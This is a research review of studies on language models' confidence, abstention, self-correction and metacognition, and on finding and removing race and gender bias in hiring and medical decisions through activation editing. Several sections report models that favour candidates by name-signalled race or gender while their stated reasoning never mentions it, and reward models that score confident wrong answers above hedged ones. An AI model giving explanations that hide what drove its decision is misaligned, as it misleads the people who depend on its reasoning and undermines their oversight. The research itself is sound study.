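Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, tested whether confidence affects a model's decision to answer a question or abstain. They gave each model 1,000 very hard factual questions from SimpleQA, rewritten as multiple choice with four options. They first measured the model's confidence without letting it abstain. To do this, they rescaled the probability the model gave to its chosen option to match observed accuracy, and called the result calibrated confidence. In a separate run, they showed the model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

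The researchers then repeated the questions with a fifth option, which let the model abstain. OpenAI's commercial model GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them. Its calibrated confidence from the first round predicted which questions it would abstain on. This effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily relevant text could be found on Wikipedia. At a confidence of 77%, the model was equally likely to answer and to abstain.

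Confidence was the best predictor but left much unexplained, with a fit of only 0.106 on a scale from 0 to 1. Abstaining also improved GPT-4o's accuracy only modestly, from 63.7% when it had to answer every question to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer. If it had declined exactly the 36.3% of questions it got wrong, its accuracy on the rest would have been 100%.

The causal test required access to activations, so the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They picked 25 questions on which the model strongly preferred its answer to abstaining and 25 on which the preference was slight. The model had answered all 50 correctly, so the contrast between the groups could not simply reflect right and wrong answers. The researchers subtracted one group's average activation from the other's to get a direction, then added or subtracted that direction at the last token before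 the answer on 500 other questions.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. It abstained on 66.5% under the strongest steering towards low confidence and on 7.0% under the strongest steering towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence steering and 53.7% with the high-confidence steering. Steering towards high confidence therefore made the model answer more questions without increasing its knowledge.

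Steering might work by changing the model's confidence or by changing the rule that turns confidence into a choice. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to confidence and 26% to the rule. That split is hard to rely on because their measure of confidence includes the probability the model gives to abstaining, and Gemma abstains exactly when that probability is the highest of the five. They also used this probability to choose the questions for the steering direction. The experiment is strong evidence that an internal direction controls abstention, but weaker evidence that the direction represents confidence in an answer rather than a general willingness to answer.

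In the last phase, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a threshold $T$, which they varied from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o's choices depended on the threshold and on its earlier confidence $C$ to about the same degree, but it did not apply the threshold literally. Leaving out a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which it was equally likely to answer and to abstain was

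$$T_{50} = 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

with both in percent. At 80% confidence this gives 46%. A model that followed the instruction would have answered for any threshold below 80%, whereas GPT-4o was already abstaining half the time at 46%. Other models had different biases, and Gemma rarely abstained at all until the researchers found a wording that worked. An operator who tells a model to answer only when it is 90% sure would have to measure what the model does with that instruction.

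### What abstention follows

Kumaran and colleagues also trained linear probes on Gemma's activation at the last token before the answer, where they had steered. The activation explained 39% of the variance in verbal confidence and 58% of the variance in calibrated confidence. The two measures carried largely separate information. For verbal confidence, the activation explained 27 percentage points more of the variance than calibrated confidence did alone. For calibrated confidence, it explained 45 points more than verbal confidence did alone. Both measures seem to reflect only part of a richer internal state.

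The same activation poorly predicted whether the answer was right. A probe for correctness reached an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for calibrated confidence. After accounting for both confidence measures, any remaining information about correctness did not predict abstention (AUROC 0.51).

The model in the earlier example recommends drug A because it learned an outdated guideline. If its activations also held a hidden sign that drug B was correct, and that sign influenced abstention, the model would decline such questions more often than its confidence suggests. The researchers found no such effect. A model that abstains when its confidence is low avoids many guesses, but it still answers when it is confidently wrong. Yax and colleagues found the same weakness in trained confidence estimates, which tended to follow output consistency on unfamiliar topics.

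The result comes from linear probes on one model, at one token, on hard trivia that the model answered without reasoning. That token comes before the model's answer. A later token, which can draw on the finished answer, might contain more information.

### Where a stated confidence comes from

In their study of verbal confidence, Kumaran and colleagues mostly used Gemma 3 27B and trivia questions with free-text answers. The prompt contained a question, the model's earlier answer, a line break and instructions for rating that answer. It ended with a colon, after which the model stated its confidence.

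The model might work out its confidence at the colon by going back to the question and answer, or it might assess the answer while processing it and retrieve the result when asked. The line break helps to distinguish these accounts because attention in such models runs only backwards, so the activation there cannot depend on the rating instructions that follow. However, the prompt opened by announcing an answer the model had given before, which may have hinted that some assessment was coming.

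The researchers intervened at several tokens, one layer at a time. Gemma has 62 layers.

| Token | Effect of steering on stated confidence | Effect of restoring the activation after scrambling the answer | Can a probe read the stated confidence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token before the answer | None | None | Weakly |
| Line break after the answer | Strong, layers 21–25 | Partial recovery, best at layer 25 | Yes |
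| Token after the line break | None | None | Yes |
| Final colon | Strong, layers 30–35 | Nearly full recovery, after layer 30 | Yes |

The near-complete recovery at the colon is unsurprising, because the activation there directly determines the model's next word. The line break is more informative because interventions there worked at earlier layers than interventions at the colon, as expected if the model first assesses the answer and later retrieves the assessment. Ablating either token also partly disrupted the ratings.

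The line break might carry only the content of the answer. To rule this out, the researchers copied the line break's activation from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating, leaving the question and answer unchanged. This lowered the rating, and copying in the other direction raised it. The shifts were larger than those from swaps between two questions with similar ratings, which controlled for the general disruption of swapping activations.

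Finally, the researchers blocked particular attention paths, mainly using a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9. Blocking the colon from attending to the question and answer changed the rating in about 10% of cases, no more than in a control. Blocking it from attending to the line break changed the rating in about 21% of cases. Blocking the line break from attending to the answer changed the rating in about 20% of cases, and did so at earlier layers. The information therefore seems to travel from the answer to the line break and then to the colon.

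Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval from the line break as the dominant route, but not the only one. Each cut left most ratings intact. In the original prompt, which has over a hundred tokens between the line break and the colon, cutting the direct path between them had no effect, probably because the information passed through the tokens in between. In Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, ablating the line break also had no effect, although patching and swapping did. The reasoning text probably held further copies of the information.

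They also tested whether stated confidence merely reflects how probable the model found the words of its answer. Six summaries of those probabilities explained 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the activation at the line break explained a further 38 percentage points, so the model also draws on something else. But stated confidence was slightly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71) than the average word probability (0.75).

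The last token before the answer had no influence on the rating, although steering there had a large effect on abstention. This could be because the abstention task put the options in the prompt and the model had to choose at that token whether to answer, whereas here it rated a completed answer. A "confidence direction" found in one task may therefore be the wrong one to read or edit in another.

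### Which errors a model notices

A model might use its assessment of a finished answer to catch mistakes. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) had Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions, state its confidence, judge in a separate run whether each answer was correct, and then answer again. Gemma judged 98% of its right answers to be correct, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% on the first attempt to 79.2% on the second.

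The researchers contrast two ways a model could make such judgments. It might rely only on the probabilities that produced the answer, or it might evaluate the answer in a partly separate computation. They argue that the first kind of model could never conclude that it had made a mistake, because it always picks the most probable word, so its own answer always looks best. This claim seems too strong, since the most probable answer may have a probability of only 30%, which is reason enough to doubt it.

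The measurements are stronger evidence. The researchers tested which signals predicted whether Gemma would flag or approve a wrong answer. The probability of the answer's words did no better than chance (AUROC 0.481), while verbal confidence reached 0.737 and a probe at the line break reached 0.958. These figures measure how well each signal predicts Gemma's verdict, which is often wrong. The probe detects a judgment that has largely formed before Gemma is prompted for one.

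When Gemma changed a wrong answer, the new answer was right about a third of the time. Verbal confidence hardly predicted which of these 856 revisions would succeed (0.524), and combining it with other outward signals did no better than chance (0.475). The probe's score of 0.614 is some evidence that the activations reflect whether the model has a better answer available, but it is too weak to rely on for any single revision. The probe did much better (0.862) on a subset of a task in which the model judges how two sentences relate.

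Kumaran and colleagues also tested the line break causally, measuring error detection with $d'$, which is 0 when the model's verdicts don't separate right answers from wrong ones at all. Scrambling the answer reduced $d'$ from 1.17 to 0.09. Restoring the line-break activation at layer 30 brought it back to 0.89, which is about 74% of the loss:

$$\frac{0.89 - 0.09}{1.17 - 0.09} = 0.74$$

Ablating the line break alone, however, had no effect at any layer. Ablating the last token of the answer severely impaired error detection, and ablating both tokens impaired it further at some layers. At layer 27, $d'$ was 0.82 with the answer's last token ablated and 0.31 with both ablated. The two tokens seem to carry overlapping copies of the evaluation. An operator could monitor the line break for signs of error, but could not disable the model's error detection by erasing the signal there.

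### The Delegate Game

A model asked how confident it is may make up an answer. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) avoids this with a design based on animal studies that let an animal opt out of a test when it is unsure.

In the Delegate Game, a model sees a hard question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. The goal is for the team to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt includes the teammate's results on earlier questions, so the model can estimate how good the teammate is. A model that can use its own confidence should answer the questions it is likely to get right and pass the rest to the teammate, without ever having to state its confidence.

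Ackerman had given each model the same questions beforehand, without a teammate, to find out which it could answer. But a model might delegate a question simply because it looks hard. Ackerman therefore calculated how strongly a model's choice to answer was related to its earlier success, controlling for the question's topic, length and other visible features. For some models, Ackerman also controlled for the model's estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer.

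In many models, keeping a question was weakly correlated with being able to answer it. Across 17 models and four question sets, the correlation never exceeded 0.3, where 1 would mean that a model kept exactly the questions it could answer. Few models showed an effect on all four sets. A model can score low on this measure because its internal confidence is a poor guide to correctness, so Ackerman also compared choices with how spread out the model's answer probabilities had been in the earlier test. The best model reached nearly 0.5 on that measure.

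Fewer models used their confidence well enough to help the team. A model with no knowledge of its own limits can always answer or always delegate, whichever scores higher. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat that strategy, by 5.4 percentage points on graduate-level science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Most models scored well below it. Some seemed to be held back by a tendency not to delegate. In GPT-5, this tendency was strong enough that it alone might explain the poor result, and some models hesitated to delegate even when their teammate's record was perfect.

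The models also relied on misleading cues. Several delegated more often when a factual question called for a number, although they answered those questions more accurately than average. Nearly 30% of the question features that predicted delegation did so in the wrong direction. An earlier report on the same game, *Do frontier LLMs know what they know...?*, found that question format also mattered. Eight of 11 models used delegation to raise their accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, but only two did so on short-answer factual questions. When the factual questions became multiple choice, several models that had failed on them succeeded.

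Ackerman's models came out between early 2024 and August 2025. The newer ones generally did better, so current models may well exceed these scores.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 frontier models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and checked whether models that differed in confidence also differed in performance. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they claimed to know the answer. The link between confidence and performance largely disappeared once the researchers removed the questions on which all models agreed. They attributed an apparent exception in mathematics to reasoning models trying to solve the problems before rating their confidence.

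This result is about stated confidence, so it does not directly contradict Ackerman's, but it suggests a better control for the Delegate Game, which is another model's mistakes, as with probes. Ackerman controlled for what models thought people would know, and questions that are hard for language models in general may not be the ones that are hard for people.

Models may also fail to act on confidence that predicts their accuracy. *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026) compared models' stated confidence with their accuracy and with how long they reasoned. Accuracy generally rose with confidence, so models could have used low confidence as a cue to reason longer. No model did so consistently, and several open models reasoned longer when they were confident.

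### Editing activations for calibration

The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports that leading models largely fail to express their uncertainty faithfully. Prompts that tell a model it has good metacognition can help, as can training that rewards it for accurate confidence. Editing activations is an alternative that does not change the model's weights.

Chatbot training may be part of the problem. Developers often train chatbots with a reward model, a second network that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that reward models give higher scores to confident wording. When they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before the correct answer, five reward models' accuracy in picking it out fell by 22.6% on average. All five also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly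 than when it was hedged.

To remove the preference, the researchers found the direction that separates hedged from direct answers and erased each answer's position along it:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - \alpha\,(p \cdot h)\,p$$

Here $h$ is the activation from which the reward model computes its score, $p$ is the direction, scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. At $\alpha = 1$ the activation's position along $p$ becomes zero. With the edit, all five models penalised hedging less. They still scored the direct wording higher on questions where they had ranked the plain answers correctly, but now scored the hedge higher where they had ranked them wrongly.

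In a second experiment, Fein and colleagues added a label of low, medium or high confidence to answers and recorded which label each reward model scored highest. A well-calibrated reward model should score "high" highest on questions it gets right and "low" highest on those it gets wrong. They used a rank correlation to measure how closely each model fit this pattern, then erased the directions associated with the three labels.

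| Reward model | Before | α = 0.5 | α = 1.0 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

*Correlation between preferred confidence label and correctness, by strength of the edit.*

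The correlation for Skywork-Qwen-8B rose from 0.182 to 0.386. The same full-strength edit cut the correlation for the two Llama-based models by more than half. Those models were better calibrated to begin with, and the directions probably carried useful information along with the bias. At $\alpha = 1.5$, the edit overshot, leaving a position of minus half the original value, and nearly all the correlation disappeared. Anyone using the method would need labelled answers to choose a strength for each model.

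Where the hedging edit worked, it removed a general bias toward confident labels that had obscured information the reward model already had. The edit cannot have taught the model which answers are right. Average accuracy on a broad benchmark for reward models was 70.1% both before and after the edit. Fein and colleagues did not train chatbots with the edited reward models, so the effect on chatbots' answers is unknown.

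Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, edited the confidence stated by open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one probe to predict how often a model would get a question right over 50 attempts, and another to predict the confidence it would state. In a Qwen model, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine below 0.04 (0 is a right angle and 1 the same direction). They conclude that the model has information about its accuracy but doesn't express it in words. The angle alone can't establish this, because the activations' values along the two directions may still be correlated. It is better evidence that a probe could predict the models' accuracy fairly well while their stated confidence was so far from it.

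Their correction starts with the first probe, which estimates the model's chance of success before it answers. In a separate run, the model states only its confidence, while the researchers steer it towards the probe's estimate. They choose the steering strength from a table they built on other questions. On competition mathematics problems, for example, a Llama model stated an average confidence of 45% without steering and 37% at a strength of −0.25, so they would use roughly −0.25 when the probe's estimate is 37%.

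On those mathematics problems, expected calibration error fell from 0.149 to 0.037 for Llama, from 0.351 to 0.033 for Mistral and from 0.360 to 0.107 for Qwen. Each steered confidence is an average over 50 responses, so a user who asks once would see a noisier figure.

The model solves the problems in a separate run without steering, so its answers stay the same. Steering changes only the stated confidence, and any information this number gives about the chance of error comes from the probe. If the probe mistakes a firm false belief for knowledge, the steered model will report high confidence in a wrong answer. Miao and Ungar kept the runs separate because, when the model stated its confidence and solved the problem in one response, stronger steering of the confidence also lowered the model's accuracy.

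Miao and Ungar compared the steered confidence with the model's unsteered confidence, its output probabilities and a prompting method, but not with the simplest alternative, showing the user the probe's estimate directly. For a clinician who only wants a percentage, that would take less work and might be just as accurate. Steering would have a clearer advantage if the corrected confidence also changed what the model did next, for example by making it look up a guideline before recommending a drug, but they did not test that.

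## Finding and removing bias in decisions about people

Interview decisions have no right answers to check against, unlike the questions used to correct a model's stated confidence, so researchers have to compare the model's decisions about the same person under different names. Karvonen and Marks did this for hiring, then removed most of the differences they found by editing activations.

### Matched résumés and realistic prompts

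In 2023, audits by Alex Tamkin and colleagues and, separately, by Akshaj Veldanda and colleagues found that a short instruction not to discriminate removed most differences by race and gender in models' decisions. Their prompts were much less detailed than an employer's would be, so Karvonen and Marks tested whether such instructions would still work in realistic prompts. They added names and pronouns to 111 real résumés from information technology workers to signal that each applicant was a Black or white man or woman.

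Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. The shortest reminds the model that discrimination is illegal. Another, taken from Tamkin and colleagues, warns of legal consequences and forbids both favouring and disfavouring historically disadvantaged groups. A third asks the model to check its assessment for hidden assumptions, and the longest sets out principles of equal treatment over several paragraphs. Karvonen and Marks mostly report averages over the four.

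In the realistic version, the prompt names an employer such as Meta or General Motors and includes a description of the company's culture from its public careers page. Some prompts also tell the model to accept only candidates in the top 10%.

With the simple prompts, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates was below 2 percentage points in all four open models. Adding Meta's description raised the gap for Mistral Small 24B from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. The gaps disappeared when the models gave brief reasons first, but came back when the prompt also told them to be highly selective. Average gaps reached 12 points across all settings, and gaps for single combinations of model, context and instruction reached 15.

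Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language on Meta's careers page caused the gaps, but the gaps were about as large after they deleted it. They also found gaps in the same direction with a description of Palantir, a data analysis company, and the cause remains unclear.

They used McNemar's test to decide whether a gap could be due to chance. The test counts only the résumés whose outcome changed with the name. In the earlier example of 200 résumés, 16 applicants got an interview only under the first set of names and 4 only under the second. If names had no systematic effect, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time.

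The direction of a bias can also depend on what the model is asked. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models from 2023 and 2024 whether they would hire a candidate, how qualified the candidate was and what salary to offer. The models were 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé and generally rated the women as more qualified. But most offered the women less money, which an audit of hiring decisions alone would have missed.

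### Bias missing from the stated reasoning

The 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision came from a selective version of the Meta prompt. For one of them, from an IT specialist with a long military career, the model gave two explanations that each seem reasonable on their own. When the résumé had the name Tamika Williams, the model recommended an interview because the candidate's government experience would transfer to a private company, but when the name was Todd Baker, it counted the same experience as a weakness and rejected the candidate.

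Karvonen and Marks also checked the justifications that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave in settings where these models were biased. They searched the texts for keywords and had GPT-4o read them, and found no mention of race or gender. They suggest that written reasoning may be a better guide to how a model reached its answer on tasks that require such reasoning, such as hard mathematics. A model can judge a résumé without writing anything down, so the reasons it gives may not be the ones that affected its decision.

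Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this kind of check. Their system needs no access to activations:

1. A language model reads 30 inputs, such as loan applications, and suggests attributes that might affect the decision.
2. For each attribute, the system writes two versions of many inputs, one that emphasises the attribute and one that removes it.
3. The model under test decides on both versions, and McNemar's test shows whether the attribute matters. The threshold is stricter the more attributes the system tries.
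4. Another model reads the reasoning wherever the decision changed. The attribute counts as an unverbalised bias if at most 30% of these responses cite it. Even a remark that the attribute is not a factor counts as citing it.

The researchers tested seven models on résumés from Karvonen and Marks and again found unverbalised biases in favour of women and Black candidates, though the gaps were smaller this time, about 3 to 5 points. They also found biases nobody had specified in advance. QwQ-32B, for example, favoured candidates who spoke Spanish, which may be legitimate for some jobs. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, and cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed.

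But models often did cite the attribute. Grok 4.1 Fast, from xAI, cited gender too often to meet the definition in four of the six versions of the gender test. Someone who reads a model's reasoning will therefore catch some biases but can't tell how many others are missing, so reasoning that doesn't mention race is weak evidence that race played no part.

### Affine concept editing, step by step

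Karvonen and Marks needed an edit that would make the model treat two groups alike without pushing it towards either. They built one for each layer of the model, with separate directions for race and gender:

1. Run the model on texts about people from two groups, such as men and women, and average the activations for each group over all tokens. Call the averages $r_+$ and $r_-$. The texts came from a synthetic dataset by Tamkin and colleagues, not from the résumés.
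2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each entry by its standard deviation $\sigma$, so that a few entries with very large values don't dominate. Scale the result to length one. This is the direction $u$.
3. Find the position of each average along $u$ and take the midpoint, $b$.
4. While the model reads a résumé, move every activation to position $b$ along $u$.

In symbols, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero:

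$$u = \frac{(r_+ - r_-)/\sigma}{\lVert (r_+ - r_-)/\sigma \rVert}, \qquad b = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(r_+ \cdot u + r_- \cdot u\bigr)$$

$$v' = v - \sum_{d \,\in\, \{\text{race},\,\text{gender}\}} \bigl(v \cdot u_d - b_d\bigr)\,u_d$$

Here $v$ is the original activation and $v'$ is the edited one. The expression in brackets is the distance from the activation's current position to the neutral value.

Suppose the two group averages lie at +3 and −1 along the gender direction, so the neutral value is (3 − 1)/2 = 1. The edit subtracts 1.6 from an activation at 2.6 and adds 1.4 to an activation at −0.4. Both end up at 1, so later layers receive no difference between them along this direction.

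Setting both activations to zero would also make them equal, but zero is much closer to one group's average (−1) than to the other's (+3). In preliminary tests, zeroing worked for two models but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. The midpoint is a less unusual input for the rest of the network. Unlike adding a fixed amount of a direction, affine editing doesn't require the researcher to know which group the model favours, or by how much.

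The edit can leave some information about gender behind. Dividing by the standard deviations usually changes the direction of $u$ from that of the plain difference between the averages, so the groups can still differ along other directions. Karvonen and Marks wanted to stop gender from affecting decisions, not to erase the concept, and they tested this by running the matched résumés again.

The gaps in interview rates fell to less than 1 percentage point in most settings and stayed below 2.5 points in all. The researchers also measured the effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and on the overall share of candidates invited to interview.

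| Model | MMLU score, before → after | Interview rate with realistic prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

The losses on MMLU range from 0.1 to 3.7 points. The changes in interview rates are larger, and Karvonen and Marks attribute them mainly to the correction of bias. Bias correction seems unlikely to explain all of the 13.5-point rise for Gemma-3 12B. If an 11-point race gap had closed entirely through a rise in the rate for white candidates, the average would have risen by 5.5 points. Closing a gender gap of the same size in the same way would have added another 5.5, for a total of 11. The edit probably also made this model more lenient towards everyone, which an employer would notice even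 if the groups had equal interview rates.

In the test that signalled race through a college's alumni network instead of a name, Karvonen and Marks compared two historically Black colleges, Howard and Morehouse, with Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. They chose Georgetown and Emory because they are in the same cities and have broadly similar academic standing. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges, so removing names from applications would not have prevented the bias. The edit greatly reduced this gap too, although the researchers had taken the race direction from texts that signalled race in other ways. They regard this as their best evidence that the models were responding to race and not to some other property of the colleges, though a successful edit can't by itself show what a direction represents.

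Karvonen and Marks detected the bias by comparing outcomes. They removed it using the internal directions, then compared outcomes again and found that the removal had worked.

### Detecting bias from activations alone

An employer might avoid these comparisons with a detector that reads the activations for one applicant and flags a biased decision. Karvonen and Marks tried the more modest task of predicting from activations which models would be biased in realistic settings.

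Researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features chosen from many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. They estimated how much each feature contributed to the model's preference for yes over no, and looked for race and gender among the most influential ones. Models with more race and gender features in that group seemed to show more bias later. The researchers drew no firm conclusion, because they had only a few models and many possible ways to run the analysis, and their attempts to predict which instructions would fail gave inconsistent results.

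Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, built a detector for single answers. They trained a linear classifier on activations from BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one question, a 58-year-old and a 28-year-old have a meeting the next morning, and the model must say who forgot about it. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. The researchers labelled an answer biased if it matched the stereotype, in this case by choosing the older person. In the middle layers, the classifier was about 90% accurate on held-out examples. The system adds a steering vector, which moves the model towards neutral answers, only when the classifier flags an activation. For one 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, accuracy on BBQ rose from 49% to 74%.

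This detector can judge a single answer only because the benchmark supplies a correct answer, which hiring decisions lack. Li and colleagues did not test their classifier on matched decisions about people. *BiasGym* (2025) describes a similar classifier, trained to distinguish biased from unbiased paragraphs written by another model, but uses it to choose which layer to steer, not to audit decisions.

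Many probes described as detecting bias only detect whether a text is about a man or a woman. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (Hai and Li, 2026) shows that the probes' accuracy depends heavily on the test texts. On pairs such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", probes for six open models were almost perfect. On more realistic text, where most sentences give no demographic information, AUROC fell to between 0.55 and 0.75.

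A short calculation explains most of the drop. Suppose a share $q$ of texts contain a clue to gender and the probe reads every clue correctly. AUROC compares random pairs of texts, one from each group. If at least one text in the pair has a clue, the probe ranks them correctly. If neither has one, it can only guess. The best possible AUROC is therefore

$$q^2 + 2q(1-q) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-q)^2$$

With clues in 30% of texts, this comes to 0.09 + 0.42 + 0.245, or about 0.76, even though the probe classifies every clue correctly. Hai and Li warn that a weak result should not count as evidence that the model is unbiased, because the audit may have been too small to detect anything. A strong result also does not show that gender affects any decision.

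Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, compared an internal measure with matched cases in two small Gemma models. They identified the sparse autoencoder feature that best predicted whether a hospital discharge summary was about a Black or a white patient. The feature was active on the words "African American", but also on mentions of cocaine, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

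They then raised this feature while the models judged whether patients might become belligerent. The share of yes answers rose by 51 percentage points in one model and 80 in the other. Raising a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the first model and raised it by 9 in the second. None of the models' explanations mentioned race. The result suggests a damaging association between race and belligerence, but the feature is also active on violent events, so raising it may have introduced the idea of violence directly.

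For a more realistic check, Ahsan and Wallace made pairs of patient notes that differed only in the stated race. They asked models questions such as whether a patient was at risk of a particular condition or should get pain medication. In all five tests, the models' preference for yes over no shifted with race. But removing the race features changed that preference by at most 2.9%, so anyone relying on those features would have concluded that race hardly mattered. Ahsan and Wallace suspect that in complex notes, race is spread across many features and mixed with clinical concepts. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race worked better. It reduced the difference in four of the five tests, but overcorrected in the test on cocaine abuse.

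To test a hiring bias detector directly, researchers could start with matched résumés. They could label each applicant by whether changing the name changes the model's decision, train a probe to predict that label from the model's activations on one version of the résumé, and test the probe on new applicants. The main difficulty is that decisions tend to flip for borderline candidates, so the probe might learn to recognise those candidates without detecting anything about race. It would therefore have to beat a baseline that uses only how close the model was to the opposite decision.

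### Edits that fail to transfer

Karvonen and Marks took their directions from a separate dataset because an earlier study had found that such edits transfer poorly. That study, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025), gave two small models short profiles of invented applicants whose names suggested a race. In university admissions, Gemma 2B accepted 62% of applicants with white names and 50% of those with Black names, whereas the racial gaps in the later study favored Black applicants. Instructions not to discriminate either increased the differences or led the model to reject nearly everyone.

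The researchers looked for a race subspace, which is a set of directions, instead of a single direction. They took two applicants, a source and a target, and replaced the part of the target's activation that lay in the subspace with the source's:

$$h_{\text{new}} = P_{\perp}\,h_{\text{target}} + P\,h_{\text{source}}$$

Here $P$ keeps the part of an activation inside the subspace and $P_{\perp}$ keeps everything else. They trained the subspace so that this swap would lead to the same decision as giving the target the source's name. For Gemma, they used a 500-dimensional subspace of the 2,048-dimensional activations. The swap matched the effect of changing the name up to 85% of the time. To remove the bias, they replaced each applicant's position in the subspace with the average over all races.

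The bias score compares the model's decisions on the same qualifications under four names, one for each of four racial groups. It is the standard deviation of the four decisions, averaged over all sets of qualifications and multiplied by 100. The score is 0 if the name never affects the decision and 50 if the model always accepts candidates from two groups and rejects those from the other two.

| Where they applied the subspace learned on admissions | Bias score, before → after | Acceptance rate, before → after |
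|---|---|---|
| Admissions, same format | 13.5 → 5.8 | 55% → 60% |
| Hiring | 7.3 → 2.7 | 66% → 70% |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 → 3.1 | 41% → 4% |
| Admissions, race stated outright | 22.3 → 4.8 | 54% → 74% |

The edit carried over from admissions to hiring. When the researchers presented the same facts as a bulleted list, the bias score fell mainly because the model rejected almost everyone, and a model that rejects every applicant gets a perfect score. When the profile stated the applicant's race, the score improved, but averaging the entire activation helped just as much, so the improvement wasn't specific to the race subspace.

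Several differences might explain why the later edit transferred better. Nguyen and Tan changed hundreds of dimensions at one token in one layer, while Karvonen and Marks changed two directions at every token in every layer. Nguyen and Tan also trained their subspace to reproduce decisions at the last token, just before the model outputs yes or no. The subspace may therefore have captured part of the decision itself, in a form specific to one prompt. The later study also used larger models. Nobody has varied these factors one at a time.

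Another option is to derive the edit from the task at hand. *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* (2026) computes a steering vector by running the same case with and without a change to the sensitive attribute and subtracting the activations. It sets the steering strength by trying a range of values and measuring the remaining bias and the accuracy at each. Deriving the vector from the task makes transfer less of a concern but requires new counterfactual runs for every task.

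### Side effects

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) changed 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet and measured the effects on the BBQ bias benchmark and other tests. Small changes did little damage to general knowledge, but large ones could make the model unusable.

The effects on bias were hard to predict. Strengthening a feature active on discussions of gender bias increased the gender bias score by 10% and, unexpectedly, the age bias score by 13%. On political questions, a feature for opposition to abortion affected answers about immigration more than a feature for immigration itself did. Anthropic had named the features after the texts in which they were active, but those texts don't determine how a feature affects the output. But strengthening a feature for neutrality or one for multiple perspectives lowered bias scores in all nine categories of BBQ, and the second did so without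 reducing accuracy.

Other studies also found that steering has unintended effects. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that steering a small model to refuse harmful requests worsened its factual recall and reasoning. Steering an unrelated feature did similar damage, so some of the harm seems to come from disturbing the activations at all. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering against stereotypes suppressed stereotyped answers in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated answers after fine-tuning. An overall bias score would not reveal this difference. *SteeringSafety* (2025) calls it entanglement when a change aimed at one kind of safe behaviour also alters others.

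Part of the trouble comes from the choice of features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) selected features using labelled examples and their measured effect on output. They could then steer a model towards topics such as baseball almost as well as fine-tuning, though prompting still worked better. For bias, however, Karvonen and Marks found that their edit succeeded in settings where four different prompts had failed. An organisation choosing between prompting and editing would have to compare them on its own task, testing for changes in overall acceptance and general ability as well as for the bias it wants to remove.

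### Asking a model how it weighs the evidence

Asking a model how much an attribute affected its decision would be much easier than editing its internal states. The models in those experiments didn't mention race or gender, but their explanations were open-ended, so asking about a specific attribute might still work. Plunkett and colleagues tested whether models can report the weight they give to an attribute when asked about it directly.

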